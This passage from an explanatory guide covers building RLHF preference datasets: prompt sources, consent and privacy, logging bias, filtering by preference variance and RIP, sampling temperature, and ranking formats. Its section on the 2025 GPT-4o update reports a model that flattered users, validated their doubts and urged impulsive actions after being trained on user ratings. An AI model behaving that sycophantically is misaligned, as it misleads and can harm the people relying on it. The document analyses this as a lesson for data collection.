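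Arena conversations also tend to be short. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of datasets, an early release of 33,000 conversations averaged 1.2 turns, so it offers little help with later messages in a long conversation.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, give a good example of how to clean this data. They sampled 50,000 votes so that 20 strong models appeared equally often, then removed duplicates, votes containing personal information and potentially harmful conversations. From the rest, they drew 16,038 comparisons made by 6,120 people. About 55% of the prompts were in English, 11% in Chinese and 11% in Russian. They used the comparisons to test reward models, but a team could prepare training data in the same way. They also note that anyone with access to the platform can repeat the collection later to cover newer models and changes in people's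 preferences.

Access is uneven, however. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studied two million of the votes that Arena uses to rank models, covering 243 models. As quoted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the study reports that Arena showed proprietary models more often and removed fewer of them. Their developers therefore received more data over time, and the study concludes that this led to overfitting to Arena instead of better models in general. A team that trains on Arena votes should expect its Arena ranking to rise even if its model is no better in general, and should test the model on prompts from other sources.

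### Consent and personal information

These collections asked for permission in different ways. WildChat's users first agreed to a statement about how the researchers would collect, use and share their data, then had to confirm in a separate window that the researchers could publish it. LMSYS obtained consent through its terms of use, which people often accept without reading. People who posted to ShareGPT chose to make their conversations public, but that isn't quite the same as agreeing to let a company train a model on them.

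No form of user consent covers other people in the conversation. A user who pastes in a colleague's email to get help with a reply also shares the colleague's words.

Zhao and colleagues used software to find and remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and other identifying details from WildChat in at least ten languages. The dataset includes 68 languages, so protection may be weaker in some of them. They kept the conversations and removed only these details, whereas LMSYS tried to remove any conversation containing personal information. WildChat's method preserves tasks such as editing a résumé, but it depends more heavily on the software finding every detail.

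Even a conversation with no names in it can help to identify someone when combined with that person's other conversations. If one mentions an illness, another an employer and a third a small town, the three together may be enough to identify the writer. WildChat replaces each internet address with a code called a hash and gives locations only to the level of a state. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could still use the hashes and browser information to link conversations from the same user. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* links conversations this way to study how people's use changes, though it treats the results with caution.

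Removing all user identifiers solves this problem, but the team can then no longer cap prompts per user or keep each user's prompts in one split. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M has little metadata. The dataset's records include a conversation number, the model's name, and language and moderation tags, but nothing to show which conversations came from the same person. A company with its own log can apply the cap and the split before deleting the identifiers.

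Developers' policies mainly distinguish between consumers and businesses. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would stop training on data sent through its API unless the customer opted in, while individual ChatGPT users have to opt out. Anthropic did not normally train on consumer chats until August 2025, when it announced new terms under which people on its Free, Pro and Max plans choose whether it may train on their new and resumed chats. It said it would keep the data of those who agree for up to five years, and the data of those who don't for 30 days. The change did not apply to business customers or to the API.

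Policies like these affect the mix of prompts as well as privacy. If a developer can train on consumers' chats but not on companies' documents, its log will contain plenty of stories and homework but few insurance claims. NVIDIA added proprietary business prompts to HelpSteer2 to fill a similar gap. If many users decline to share their chats, the log will overrepresent those who agree, who may ask for different things than those who decline.

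### Requests that people stop making

A log records what people asked a particular model to do, which depends on what they think it can do. Someone who asks a chatbot to proofread a letter in Polish and gets nonsense back will probably not ask again, so later logs won't include such requests from them even if they still need the help.

Logged prompts overrepresent tasks the model already does well, because users stop requesting tasks at which it fails. Suppose two tasks are equally useful, and each user keeps requesting a task until the model first fails at it. If the model succeeds with probability p, a user makes 1 / (1 − p) requests on average. That is 10 requests for a task at which it succeeds 90% of the time and 1.1 for one at which it succeeds 10% of the time, so the log will contain nine times as many prompts for the first task. Real users are more patient with some failures and hear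 about others from friends, but the log is still biased toward tasks the model does well.

A shortage of prompts for a task can reinforce itself. The reward model is trained on few comparisons for that task, so the policy gets little training in it, and the next log will again contain few requests for it. The shortage of instructions among the prompts submitted to GPT-3 was an extreme case.

In HelpSteer3, labelers expressed weaker preferences on the multilingual prompts than on the others. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, whose users wrote them before April 2023. Wang and colleagues suggest that these users had "managed their expectations" and sent simpler requests in languages other than English because models were weak in them. Different models would then have given similar answers. They also suggest that the multilingual labelers, who came from a different company, may have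 been trained to be more cautious. The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet labelers expressed strong preferences on them, so the age of the prompts can't be the only factor. People may already have trusted ChatGPT with code.

The prompts in a log can depend heavily on which model users were talking to. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, Llama-2-13B-chat and Vicuna-33B each had about 30,000 conversations on the same website. A moderation tool flagged something the user had written in 2.8% of the conversations with Llama, which almost never produced flagged content in reply, and in 23% of those with Vicuna, which usually did. The counts include repeated prompts, so a few persistent users could explain part of the gap. Visitors could also pick their model, and those who wanted explicit stories may have chosen one that would write them. Either way, a team that looked only at Llama's log would have badly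 underestimated how many people wanted such content.

Old logs are especially likely to lack tasks that models have since learned to do. Wang and colleagues note that people once used language models for short code and now bring them complex programming and debugging problems. Prompts from 2023 can't contain many of these problems. A team can collect fresh prompts after each major improvement, but users need time to discover what the improved model can do. Labelers will therefore have to write the first prompts for a new skill.

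Some people ask for things the model can't do, and a team should avoid discarding these prompts. One of Ouyang and colleagues' sample prompts asks the model to look up "cowboy" on Google, which it couldn't do. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded WildChat conversations in which the model refused immediately, because they contained no real exchange to analyze. That made sense for a study of conversations, but a team collecting prompts doesn't need the old model's answer, and a request the old model refused may be one the new model should learn to handle.

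## Comparing, mixing and filtering prompt sources

Prompts from labelers and prompts from logs have nearly opposite weaknesses:

| | Prompts from labelers | Logged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any task the team thinks to request, but only as varied as the people writing | Many people's tasks, but few that the current model does badly |
| Realism | Invented needs | Real needs, mixed with tests, scripts and jailbreaks |
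| Difficulty | The team can ask for harder prompts | Depends on what users think the model can do |
| Cost | Writing and judging | Cleaning and judging, once there is a product |
| Privacy | Few risks if labelers invent the details | Requires consent and removal of personal information |
| Control | High | Low, apart from choosing what to keep |

Judging responses is expensive whichever prompt source a team uses. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* puts the price of a small contract for comparisons at about $500,000.

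A team may also be able to learn from private data while building its new comparisons on public prompts. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) presents a method that does this and protects the private dataset with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. The paper reports that the method beat fine-tuning on the private data under the same limit, even when both approaches used the same prompts. Better public prompts therefore don't fully explain the advantage.

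Prompt sources have different weaknesses, so a mixture usually makes sense. A team that can afford to label 10,000 prompts might draw 6,000 at random from its log and 2,500 from categories that are rare in the log, and have labelers write 1,500 for tasks that nobody has requested. The random sample shows how the reward model does on ordinary requests. If the team records where each prompt came from, it can measure the reward model's accuracy on each source and adjust the mix in the next batch.

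### Experiments that change only the prompts

The right proportions are mostly guesswork, because few experiments change only the source of the prompts. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It compares 20,000 logged prompts from WildChat with 20,000 that Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote after seeing eight WildChat prompts at a time. The same model then wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst for DPO.

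The source of the prompts made little difference. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 48.4% with the logged prompts and 49.1% with the imitations. Arena-Hard scores were also within a point of each other. The logged prompts did slightly better on WildBench (41.5 against 40.0), whose tasks come from WildChat. The quality of the examples mattered more. When the model imitated a filtered set of WildChat prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose to 53.6%.

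*Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) reports a similar comparison with 20,000 prompts from each of three sources. Prompts from the project's own generator, which starts from sampled keywords, did better than imitations of existing prompts and better than UltraFeedback, a manually collected set. The paper's suggested explanation is that the keywords made the generator's prompts more diverse.

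Neither experiment compared labelers' prompts with users' prompts or used human labels. No published experiment appears to have done both, although one may exist. Such an experiment would be simple to design. The same labelers would judge responses to 5,000 prompts of each kind, and a team would train one reward model on each set of judgments. The team would then have to test both models on both kinds of prompt, since each would probably do best on the kind it was trained on.

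### Who should judge the responses

When a prompt comes from a log, the labeler normally doesn't know the person who wrote it. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. They conceded that labelers who saw only the prompt might still misread the user's intention. If a user pastes in a cover letter and writes "make this better", a labeler can't know whether the user wants it shorter, warmer or grammatically correct. Skipping such prompts avoids some bad labels, but it also removes examples that could teach the model to ask for clarification.

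Some evidence suggests that strangers are poor judges of personal preferences. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), annotators predicted other people's preferences in 300 cases and were often wrong. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that human judges agreed 94% of the time on ordinary prompts, but only 40% of the time on prompts personalized for a particular user. This is weak evidence because the samples were so small that the margins of error (15 and 43 points) overlap. Strangers also did badly at the related task of reading emotions in posts. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), their agreement with the writers' own readings ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

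The writer of a prompt knows what they meant, but often can't tell whether the answer is right. For example, someone who asks which of two drugs is safer during pregnancy probably doesn't know, so a pharmacist would be a better judge of the response.

A person who writes a prompt may also prefer responses that flatter them. Lambert asks whether the same person should write a prompt and judge the responses, and credits John Schulman, first author of the paper that introduced PPO, with inspiring the question. The concern is sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. Someone who asks for comments on their own poem may prefer a response that calls it moving to one that points out the clichés, while a stranger has less reason to. Lambert lists this as an open question and gives no data.

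### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case linking user feedback to sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thought that user feedback, which can favor agreeable responses, had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

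This is good evidence that users' approval can hide the problem. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. A team that trains and tests a model on the same kind of approval could easily repeat this mistake.

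The case is much weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that changes that looked beneficial separately had combined badly. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives results for a version trained without the ratings, which would be needed to isolate their effect.

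Thumbs ratings also differ from paid comparisons in that a user rates a single response, without instructions, and often on something that matters to them. A labeler who invented a business plan to fill a quota has less reason to enjoy hearing it praised. To measure writers' bias toward agreement, a team could have writers and strangers judge the same pairs, each with one response that agrees with the writer and one that correctly disagrees. The bias would be how much more often the writers chose the response that agreed.

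### Judging during a live conversation

In a live conversation, the prompt writer more or less has to judge the responses, because someone must choose between the candidates before the next message. If a second labeler chose, both would have to work at the same time, and the writer would have to wait at every turn. Lambert concludes that collecting several turns isn't really practical if the writer can't label the responses.

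A team can still get a second opinion later by storing both candidates at every turn and having another labeler judge the pairs without seeing which the writer chose. Because the team pays for each conversation to be read twice, it might do this only where flattery is likely, such as when people ask for feedback on their own work or plans.

### Quotas, duplicates and test questions

A large log contains far more prompts than a team can label. After removing spam and personal information, the team must still choose which of the remaining prompts to label.

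One approach is to sample from categories so that no domain is neglected. Hu, Li and colleagues did this at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, in *Towards Comprehensive Preference Data Collection for Reward Modeling* (2024), because a reward model can be accurate in one domain and imprecise in another. The best proportions are hard to know in advance. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) analyzes five preference datasets and finds that the best mix depends on the task. It also presents a selection from them that is 30% smaller than one of the five, TuluDPO, but gives better results.

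Maximizing variety can hurt performance. Yu and colleagues tested a filter that tagged the topics and intentions in each prompt and dropped prompts whose tags already appeared in the selection. It kept about half of 20,000 WildChat prompts. The AlpacaEval win rate fell from 48.4% to 40.1%, although scores on Arena-Hard and WildBench rose by about two points. Such a filter keeps a strange prompt as readily as a typical one, so common requests lose most of their weight.

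Public datasets often contain prompts taken from one another, so a team that pools them should expect duplicates. *RMGAP* (2026) describes a test for reward models that draws its prompts from seven datasets. Removing non-English prompts and prompts with explicit personas left 4,275, of which 712 were exact duplicates and 192 were near-duplicates, about a fifth in total.

As with LMSYS-Chat-1M, the pool may contain test questions. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA removed any prompt that shared a run of seven words with a prompt in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A small proportion did, and the overlap may exist because both collections include conversations that people shared from ChatGPT. The two collections' responses came from different models, so a reward model couldn't simply have memorized their scores. The seven-word rule is crude, because it would match many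 unrelated requests that contain "Write a short story about a dog" but miss a reworded test question.

### Filtering by difficulty

A team with a large pool can also filter out prompts that its model already answers well. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 and their own fine-tuned model answer each prompt, and scored both answers with an existing reward model. They kept the prompt only if

r(x, GPT-4's answer) − r(x, own model's answer) > ε

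where ε is a threshold set in advance. This removed about 10% of the prompts. It drops those that their model already answers about as well as GPT-4, but also those on which GPT-4 fails just as badly, which may be the hardest of all. Hu and colleagues tested later steps of their pipeline but not this one, so its benefit is unknown.

Research on training models to solve math problems provides better tests, though a program checks the answers and nobody labels comparisons. In *Train at Moving Edge* (2026), moderately difficult prompts contributed most consistently to learning. Records from earlier in training were an unreliable guide, since many of the prompts selected from them had become easy. A prompt's difficulty depends on the current model, which may explain why filtering by the dataset's fixed difficulty levels gave no improvement in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026).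 A filter that estimated each prompt's value with the help of a model improved two of the six models tested, by 1.7 and 0.8 points.

One method in the same experiments generated responses first and then discarded the uninformative prompts. It lost 1.8 points because the discarded responses used up part of the computing budget. This waste matters less when people judge the responses, because generating a response usually costs far less than paying someone to read it.

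### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose choosing prompts by how strongly a reward model distinguishes among responses to them. They sample several responses to a prompt x from the model they are about to train. For every pair, they use the Bradley-Terry formula to compute p(i, j), the probability that a labeler would prefer response i to response j. The preference variance is the variance of these probabilities. Each pair appears in both orders, so the mean is always ½, and the variance is

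PVar(x) = average over all pairs i ≠ j of (p(i, j) − ½)²

If all responses get the same score, every probability is ½ and the variance is 0. The variance approaches its maximum of 0.25 when the reward model gives every pair a probability close to 0 or 1. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" has low variance because the answers are all alike, while "How to hack a computer?" has high variance if some responses comply and others refuse.

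One unusual response has less influence on the variance than on the gap between the best and worst responses. Suppose five responses score 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3. The gap is 3, but only four of the ten pairs have different scores, and the variance is 0.08. If the scores are 0, 0, 0, 3 and 3, the gap is still 3, but six pairs differ and the variance rises to 0.12.

Guo and colleagues justify the measure with a theorem that limits the size of the DPO update from a prompt to a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance, computed with the policy's own implicit rewards. But the proof averages over random pairs of responses without using the labels. At the start of DPO, the policy is identical to the reference model, so all implicit rewards are 0 and every prompt has zero variance. The theorem would then allow no update, yet DPO learns from its first step because the labels determine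 which response becomes more likely. The evidence for preference variance therefore has to come from the experiments.

For the main experiment, Guo and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt at temperature 0.7 and scored them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained separate models with DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest. In each case, the reward model chose the preferred and rejected responses. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows:

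| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The high-variance half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Guo and colleagues put the standard error of each result at 1 to 2 points, so most of these gains could individually be noise. But the high-variance half did better in all four cases, and again on Arena-Hard, which suggests a real but small benefit.

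High variance also beat a large gap between the best and worst responses in all six comparisons on two other datasets. In Guo and colleagues' figures, its length-adjusted advantage was largest with the middle of three reward models, which doesn't support their claim that the advantage grew with the smallest and least reliable one.

The paper's most striking result is that training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the whole dataset. This time the training used the dataset's original labels, which the paper describes as human, although UltraFeedback is generally known as a dataset that GPT-4 labeled. There was also no control trained on a random 10%, so the improvement might come from training on less data rather than from choosing the right prompts.

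### Filtering by the rejected response

Yu and colleagues reach a partly opposite conclusion. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), assumes that a bad prompt reveals itself through bad and inconsistent responses. A fragment of a film script with no question attached, for example, leaves the model to guess what to do. Once they have the best and worst of 64 responses, they keep a prompt only if it passes three tests:

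- The worst response scores above the median for worst responses.
- It is also longer than the median.
- The gap between the best and worst scores is below the median.

These rules kept 4,538 of the 20,000 WildChat prompts. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 were much larger than those from preference variance:

| Model and prompts | Win rate without filtering | Win rate with RIP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, WildChat | 48.4% | 57.8% |
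| Llama 3.3 70B, WildChat | 54.3% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HelpSteer2 | 25.2% | 34.6% |

Judging prompts by their responses worked better than judging the prompts directly. When Yu and colleagues had a much larger Llama model rate the prompts' usefulness, the AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly below the unfiltered result, though Arena-Hard and WildBench scores improved.

RIP selects prompts with a small gap, while Guo and colleagues select those with high variance. The number of responses per prompt may explain part of the conflict. If a prompt produces a broken response 2% of the time, the chance of getting at least one is 73% with 64 responses but only 10% with five. The gap in RIP is therefore sensitive to rare failures, whereas preference variance mostly reflects ordinary differences between responses. A team could first drop prompts whose worst responses are broken and then choose those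 with high variance from the rest, though neither study tried this.

RIP also removes prompts that some teams need. GPT-4 or a large Llama model refused 12% of the WildChat prompts at least once in several attempts, and the filter removed all of them. Refusals tend to be short and to score low, so the filter would discard many of the prompts needed for safety comparisons. The length rule also tends to remove questions with short correct answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with large gaps, many of them about code and other technical subjects, aren't necessarily bad. A team that uses RIP should set its safety prompts aside first and apply the thresholds within each category.

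Both studies trained policies with DPO, so they don't show whether the selected prompts would produce a better reward model. A reward model may well need examples of unclear prompts and poor responses, because it will have to score them later. The HelpSteer2 result also doesn't show that RIP saves money on labeling, because the filter used human ratings of the responses that NVIDIA had already paid for. To save money, a team would have to filter prompts with an existing reward model before labeling, which would risk discarding the prompts on which that model is wrong. Labeling a random sample of the discarded prompts would show how often this happens.

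## Sampling candidate responses for each prompt

Once a team has its prompts, it needs responses for labelers to compare. It has to decide which versions of its model to sample, at what temperature, and how many times per prompt. These choices all affect how much the responses differ, which matters because labelers can't express a preference between responses that are the same.

### Why two samples can be nearly identical

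Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and a team samples two responses from one model at temperature 0.2. The model might produce these (invented) answers:

- "Blot the stain with a clean cloth and cover it with salt. After ten minutes, rinse with cold water."
- "Blot the stain with a clean cloth, then cover it with salt. Rinse with cold water after ten minutes."

The labeler has to pick more or less at random, so the team has paid for a label with little useful information. At temperature 1, the second answer might have suggested dish soap and warned against the dryer because heat sets the stain. The labeler could then have preferred the answer with the warning, and the reward model could have learned from that preference.

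A rough calculation shows how quickly variety disappears. Suppose a short response has 20 points where the model has two plausible next words, and one word always scores 2 higher than the other. Two samples are identical only if they have the same word at all 20 points.

| Temperature | Chance of the higher-scoring word | Chance that two samples match at one point | Chance that they match at all 20 |
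|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 96% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 99.93% | 99% |

Longer responses have more such points, so exact copies are rarer. But two responses can give the same advice in different words, and such a pair is hardly more useful to a labeler than two exact copies.

A very high temperature can also produce garbled responses. Suppose that at every token the only alternative to a sensible choice is a wrong one with a score 8 lower. In a 300-token response, the chance of at least one wrong token is 10% at temperature 1 and 76% at temperature 1.5. Labelers will easily reject garbled responses, but a reward model learns little from these comparisons if the policy seldom produces such text. Many teams therefore add nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability such as 0.9.

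### Using more than one version of the model

To make the responses in each pair as diverse as possible, Touvron and colleagues sampled them from two different variants of Llama 2 and also varied the temperature. A second variant can add differences that temperature can't. For example, if one variant almost never mentions that heat sets a stain, sampling it again at a higher temperature is an unreliable way to get the warning, while another variant may include it every time.

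If a team samples from two model variants and the newer one wins most of the pairs, a reward model can predict the labels fairly well by recognizing the newer variant's traits, such as a common opening phrase. The same could happen if lower-temperature responses usually win. A team can guard against this by recording the variant and temperature used for each response, checking whether one setting nearly always wins, and including some pairs in which both responses come from the same setting.

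Most of the responses that InstructGPT's labelers compared came from supervised fine-tuned models, and Ouyang and colleagues added some from policies trained with PPO. It may be worth sampling from older versions of a model too. *ALMA* (2024), which aligns a model with very few human annotations, compares responses from only the latest model with responses from only the initial fine-tuned models, using 200 responses per prompt in each case. Using only the latest model gave better results on average, but it reinforced hallucination and did worse on some categories of prompt, such as science and engineering. A team can also sample from other developers' models, which adds variety but makes more of the responses off-policy.

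### The best temperature for Llama 2

Touvron and colleagues also looked for the best sampling temperature for Llama 2. They drew up to 100 responses to each prompt at several temperatures, scored them with their reward model, and recorded the highest score. The best temperature changed during training. For the model tuned with RLHF, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 responses. They concluded that a team with limited computing power needs to readjust the temperature as its model changes.

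A likely reason is that reinforcement learning concentrates the policy's probability on high-scoring responses, so getting the same variety from the tuned model would take a higher temperature.

The temperatures in this result, 1.2 and 1.3, may not be best for pairs that people will label. The team wanted the best response for rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on the highest-scoring of many responses. Ninety-nine poor responses do no harm there if the hundredth is excellent. In a labeled pair, the labeler reads both responses, so a poor one takes up half of the comparison.

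The two goals can conflict. Suppose four responses score 5, 5, 6 and 6 at a low temperature and 1, 2, 3 and 9 at a high one. The high temperature produces the highest reward, but half of its six possible pairs contain two bad responses, and labelers would spend their time on those pairs deciding which is less bad. A team that draws only two responses per prompt is also much less likely to get the 9.

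### Tests of temperature in preference data

Later experiments trained models on preference pairs sampled at different temperatures, which is closer to what a team needs to know. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, sampled five responses to each prompt from Google's Gemma-2-9B, scored them with a reward model, and trained Gemma with DPO on the best and worst. A stronger model wrote the first four tokens of every response, which made the responses somewhat better, and Gemma wrote the rest. The results on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, were as follows:

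| Temperature | Reward gap between best and worst | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0148 | 70.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.0153 | 71.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.0157 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0162 | 70.6% |

The average reward hardly changed, so higher temperatures produced more contrast without making the typical response worse. The paper attributes the drop at 0.8 to responses containing more tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. But the win rates differ by only 1.8 points, and Guo and colleagues report a standard error of 1 to 2 points for their own results on this benchmark. The table is therefore better evidence that any temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 works than that 0.7 is best.

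*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) tests higher temperatures on Mistral 7B. Lowering the temperature toward 1 produced better models, but lowering it much further made the responses too similar and the results worse. The paper compares alignment to training a search engine, which improves most when trained on wrong results that look almost right. By this account, a moderate temperature helps because it makes the rejected responses harder to tell from the good ones.

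A separate experiment on school math problems supports this. The preferred response was always a correct answer, and the researchers varied only the rejected one, using an answer to an unrelated problem, an answer to a similar problem, a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, and a wrong answer sampled at a more moderate temperature. Each type of rejected response produced a better model than the one before it. The two responses therefore shouldn't be chosen to be as different as possible, at least when a program can tell which answer is right. A person judging two very similar answers will make more mistakes, and those mistakes could cancel the benefit.

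The cutoff for nucleus sampling seems to matter even less. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sampled pairs at temperature 1 with cutoffs of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, where 1 keeps every token. The models trained on these pairs with DPO beat the starting model 57.9%, 57.1% and 57.5% of the time, respectively.

Researchers often choose a temperature near 0.7 and keep it. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses 0.7 for the responses it compares, and Guo and colleagues used the same value. This is a sensible starting point for an ordinary chat model, but none of these temperature tests used human labels, and the best value clearly depends on the model. A team can check its setting cheaply by having labelers judge a few hundred pairs at each of three temperatures. The labelers can use Llama 2's scale, which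 records whether the chosen response is significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/ unsure". If a third of the pairs get the last rating at one temperature and a tenth do at the next higher one, the lower temperature is probably too low.

### Ranking several responses at once

A labeler can judge several responses to a prompt after reading the prompt once. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses per prompt to collect comparisons faster. Ranking K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair.

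InstructGPT's labelers first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the responses. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the team dropped tied pairs before training, so a ranking of four responses with one tied pair gave five comparisons instead of six.

InstructGPT's team saw overfitting when it shuffled these comparisons because the reward model was trained on each response repeatedly. In a ranking of nine, every response appears in eight comparisons, so a single pass through the shuffled data trains the model on it in eight separate updates, and the model memorizes it a little more with each one.

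When all of a prompt's comparisons are in one batch, the reward model is updated once on all of them, and averaging their losses gives a ranking of nine responses the same weight as a ranking of four. Batching them together also saves computing time, because the reward model scores each response once and reuses the score in all of that response's comparisons. With nine responses per prompt, each response appears in eight comparisons, and a batch of 64 prompts could contain up to 2,304.

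### What 60,000 comparisons require

Suppose a team wants 60,000 comparisons. Collecting them as pairs takes 60,000 prompts, and labelers have to read 120,000 responses. Ranking four responses per prompt takes only 10,000 prompts and 40,000 responses. A format in between has the labeler pick the best of four responses, which gives three comparisons per prompt because the winner beats each of the others.

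| Format | Prompts | Responses to read | Comparisons that don't follow from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 60,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| Best of four | 20,000 | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Ranking of four | 10,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Ranking of nine | about 1,700 | about 15,000 | about 13,300 |

Rankings of four reduce the reading by two-thirds but cover only a sixth as many prompts. The comparisons are also less informative, as the last column shows. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third comparison adds nothing new. Only comparisons between neighbors in the ranking add information, three in a ranking of four and eight in a ranking of nine.

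One ranking mistake can likewise affect several comparisons. A labeler who ranks the best of four responses last gets three of the six comparisons wrong, while a labeler who misjudges a single pair gets only one wrong.

To rank responses, labelers have to compare them as well as read them. Sorting four items can take five head-to-head comparisons, and sorting nine can take 19, even with the most efficient method. Labelers can take shortcuts when some responses are obviously bad, but nine decent answers to a hard question would be tiring to put in order. Jinnai and Honda assume in their experiments that the cost of a ranking grows in proportion to the number of responses, and concede that this favors long rankings.

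For Llama 2, Meta had annotators compare pairs of responses so that it could collect more varied prompts. It gathered about 1.42 million comparisons, one for each prompt and its earlier conversation. If annotators had ranked four responses per prompt, which yields six comparisons, the same number of comparisons would have covered only about 236,000 prompts.

### More prompts or more responses?

Touvron and colleagues didn't test whether the extra prompts were worth it, but other researchers have tried to. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, took prompts and pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data and added responses from two other models. They kept the total at 48,000 responses and varied how many prompts these covered. One reward model ranked the responses, and another scored the models trained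 on them:

| Model and training method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 16,000 prompts, 3 each | 12,000 prompts, 4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, whole ranking | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, best response only | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, whole ranking | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, best response only | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Using more responses on fewer prompts gave better scores in every row. Song and colleagues argue that a few prompts are enough to bring out a model's existing knowledge, and that longer rankings give the model a clearer signal.

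Much of the gain may have come simply from giving the model better responses to imitate, since the best of four responses is usually better than the best of two. In the "best response only" rows, the model was trained to imitate the top response without using the ranking, yet it improved about as much. A reward model doesn't imitate responses, so it wouldn't benefit in this way. The extra responses also came from different models than the original pairs, which may have helped by adding variety.

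Jinnai and Honda went much further in the same direction. They kept the number of labeled responses fixed while giving each prompt up to 128 of them, and trained Mistral 7B with DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt. One reward model supplied the labels and another compared the result with the starting model:

| Responses per prompt | Share of prompts used | Win rate over the starting model |
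|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 57.1% |
| 4 | Half | 58.2% |
| 8 | A quarter | 58.0% |
| 128 | 1 in 64 | 52.9% |

Varying the number of responses per prompt between two and eight made almost no difference. Using 128 left so few prompts that most of the benefit of training disappeared. The balance also depends on the task. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, eight responses did well despite there being fewer prompts. Jinnai and Honda suspect that a model can learn helpfulness from a few very good responses but needs to see a wide range of material to learn what to avoid.

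The results for reward models suggest the opposite. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on different amounts of data and tested how well they could pick the best of several responses. Adding more varied prompts helped more than adding more varied responses to the same prompts. This makes sense because a reward model has to score responses to prompts that no labeler has seen. The study focused mainly on reasoning tasks, where the training labels indicated whether an answer was correct, so the result may not carry over fully to human preferences about text such as letters or recipes.

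Of the three studies, only the one by Hou and colleagues tested reward models, and its results support the use of pairs for Llama 2. But the case for pairs depends on having plenty of good prompts. A team with a large log can easily find 60,000, while one that pays doctors to write medical questions may have only 5,000. The second team would probably do better to collect four responses to each prompt than to stop at 5,000 comparisons.

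### Sampling more responses than labelers read

Because responses are easy to generate, a team can sample many more than it shows to labelers. When a model judges the responses, extra ones keep helping for a while. In Wang and colleagues' InCo-DPO experiments, results leveled off at about five responses per prompt. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* also reports gains from longer lists of candidates, though each addition helped less. *ALMA* reports that the quality of the best response was still rising at 200. Having people read 200 responses to every prompt is impractical, so a team needs a way to choose two of them without human judgment.

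Jinnai and Honda's method does this by measuring how similar the responses are in meaning. A separate model turns each response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and responses with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For two responses a and b, the method computes

score(a, b) = s(a) + s(b) − λ u(a, b)

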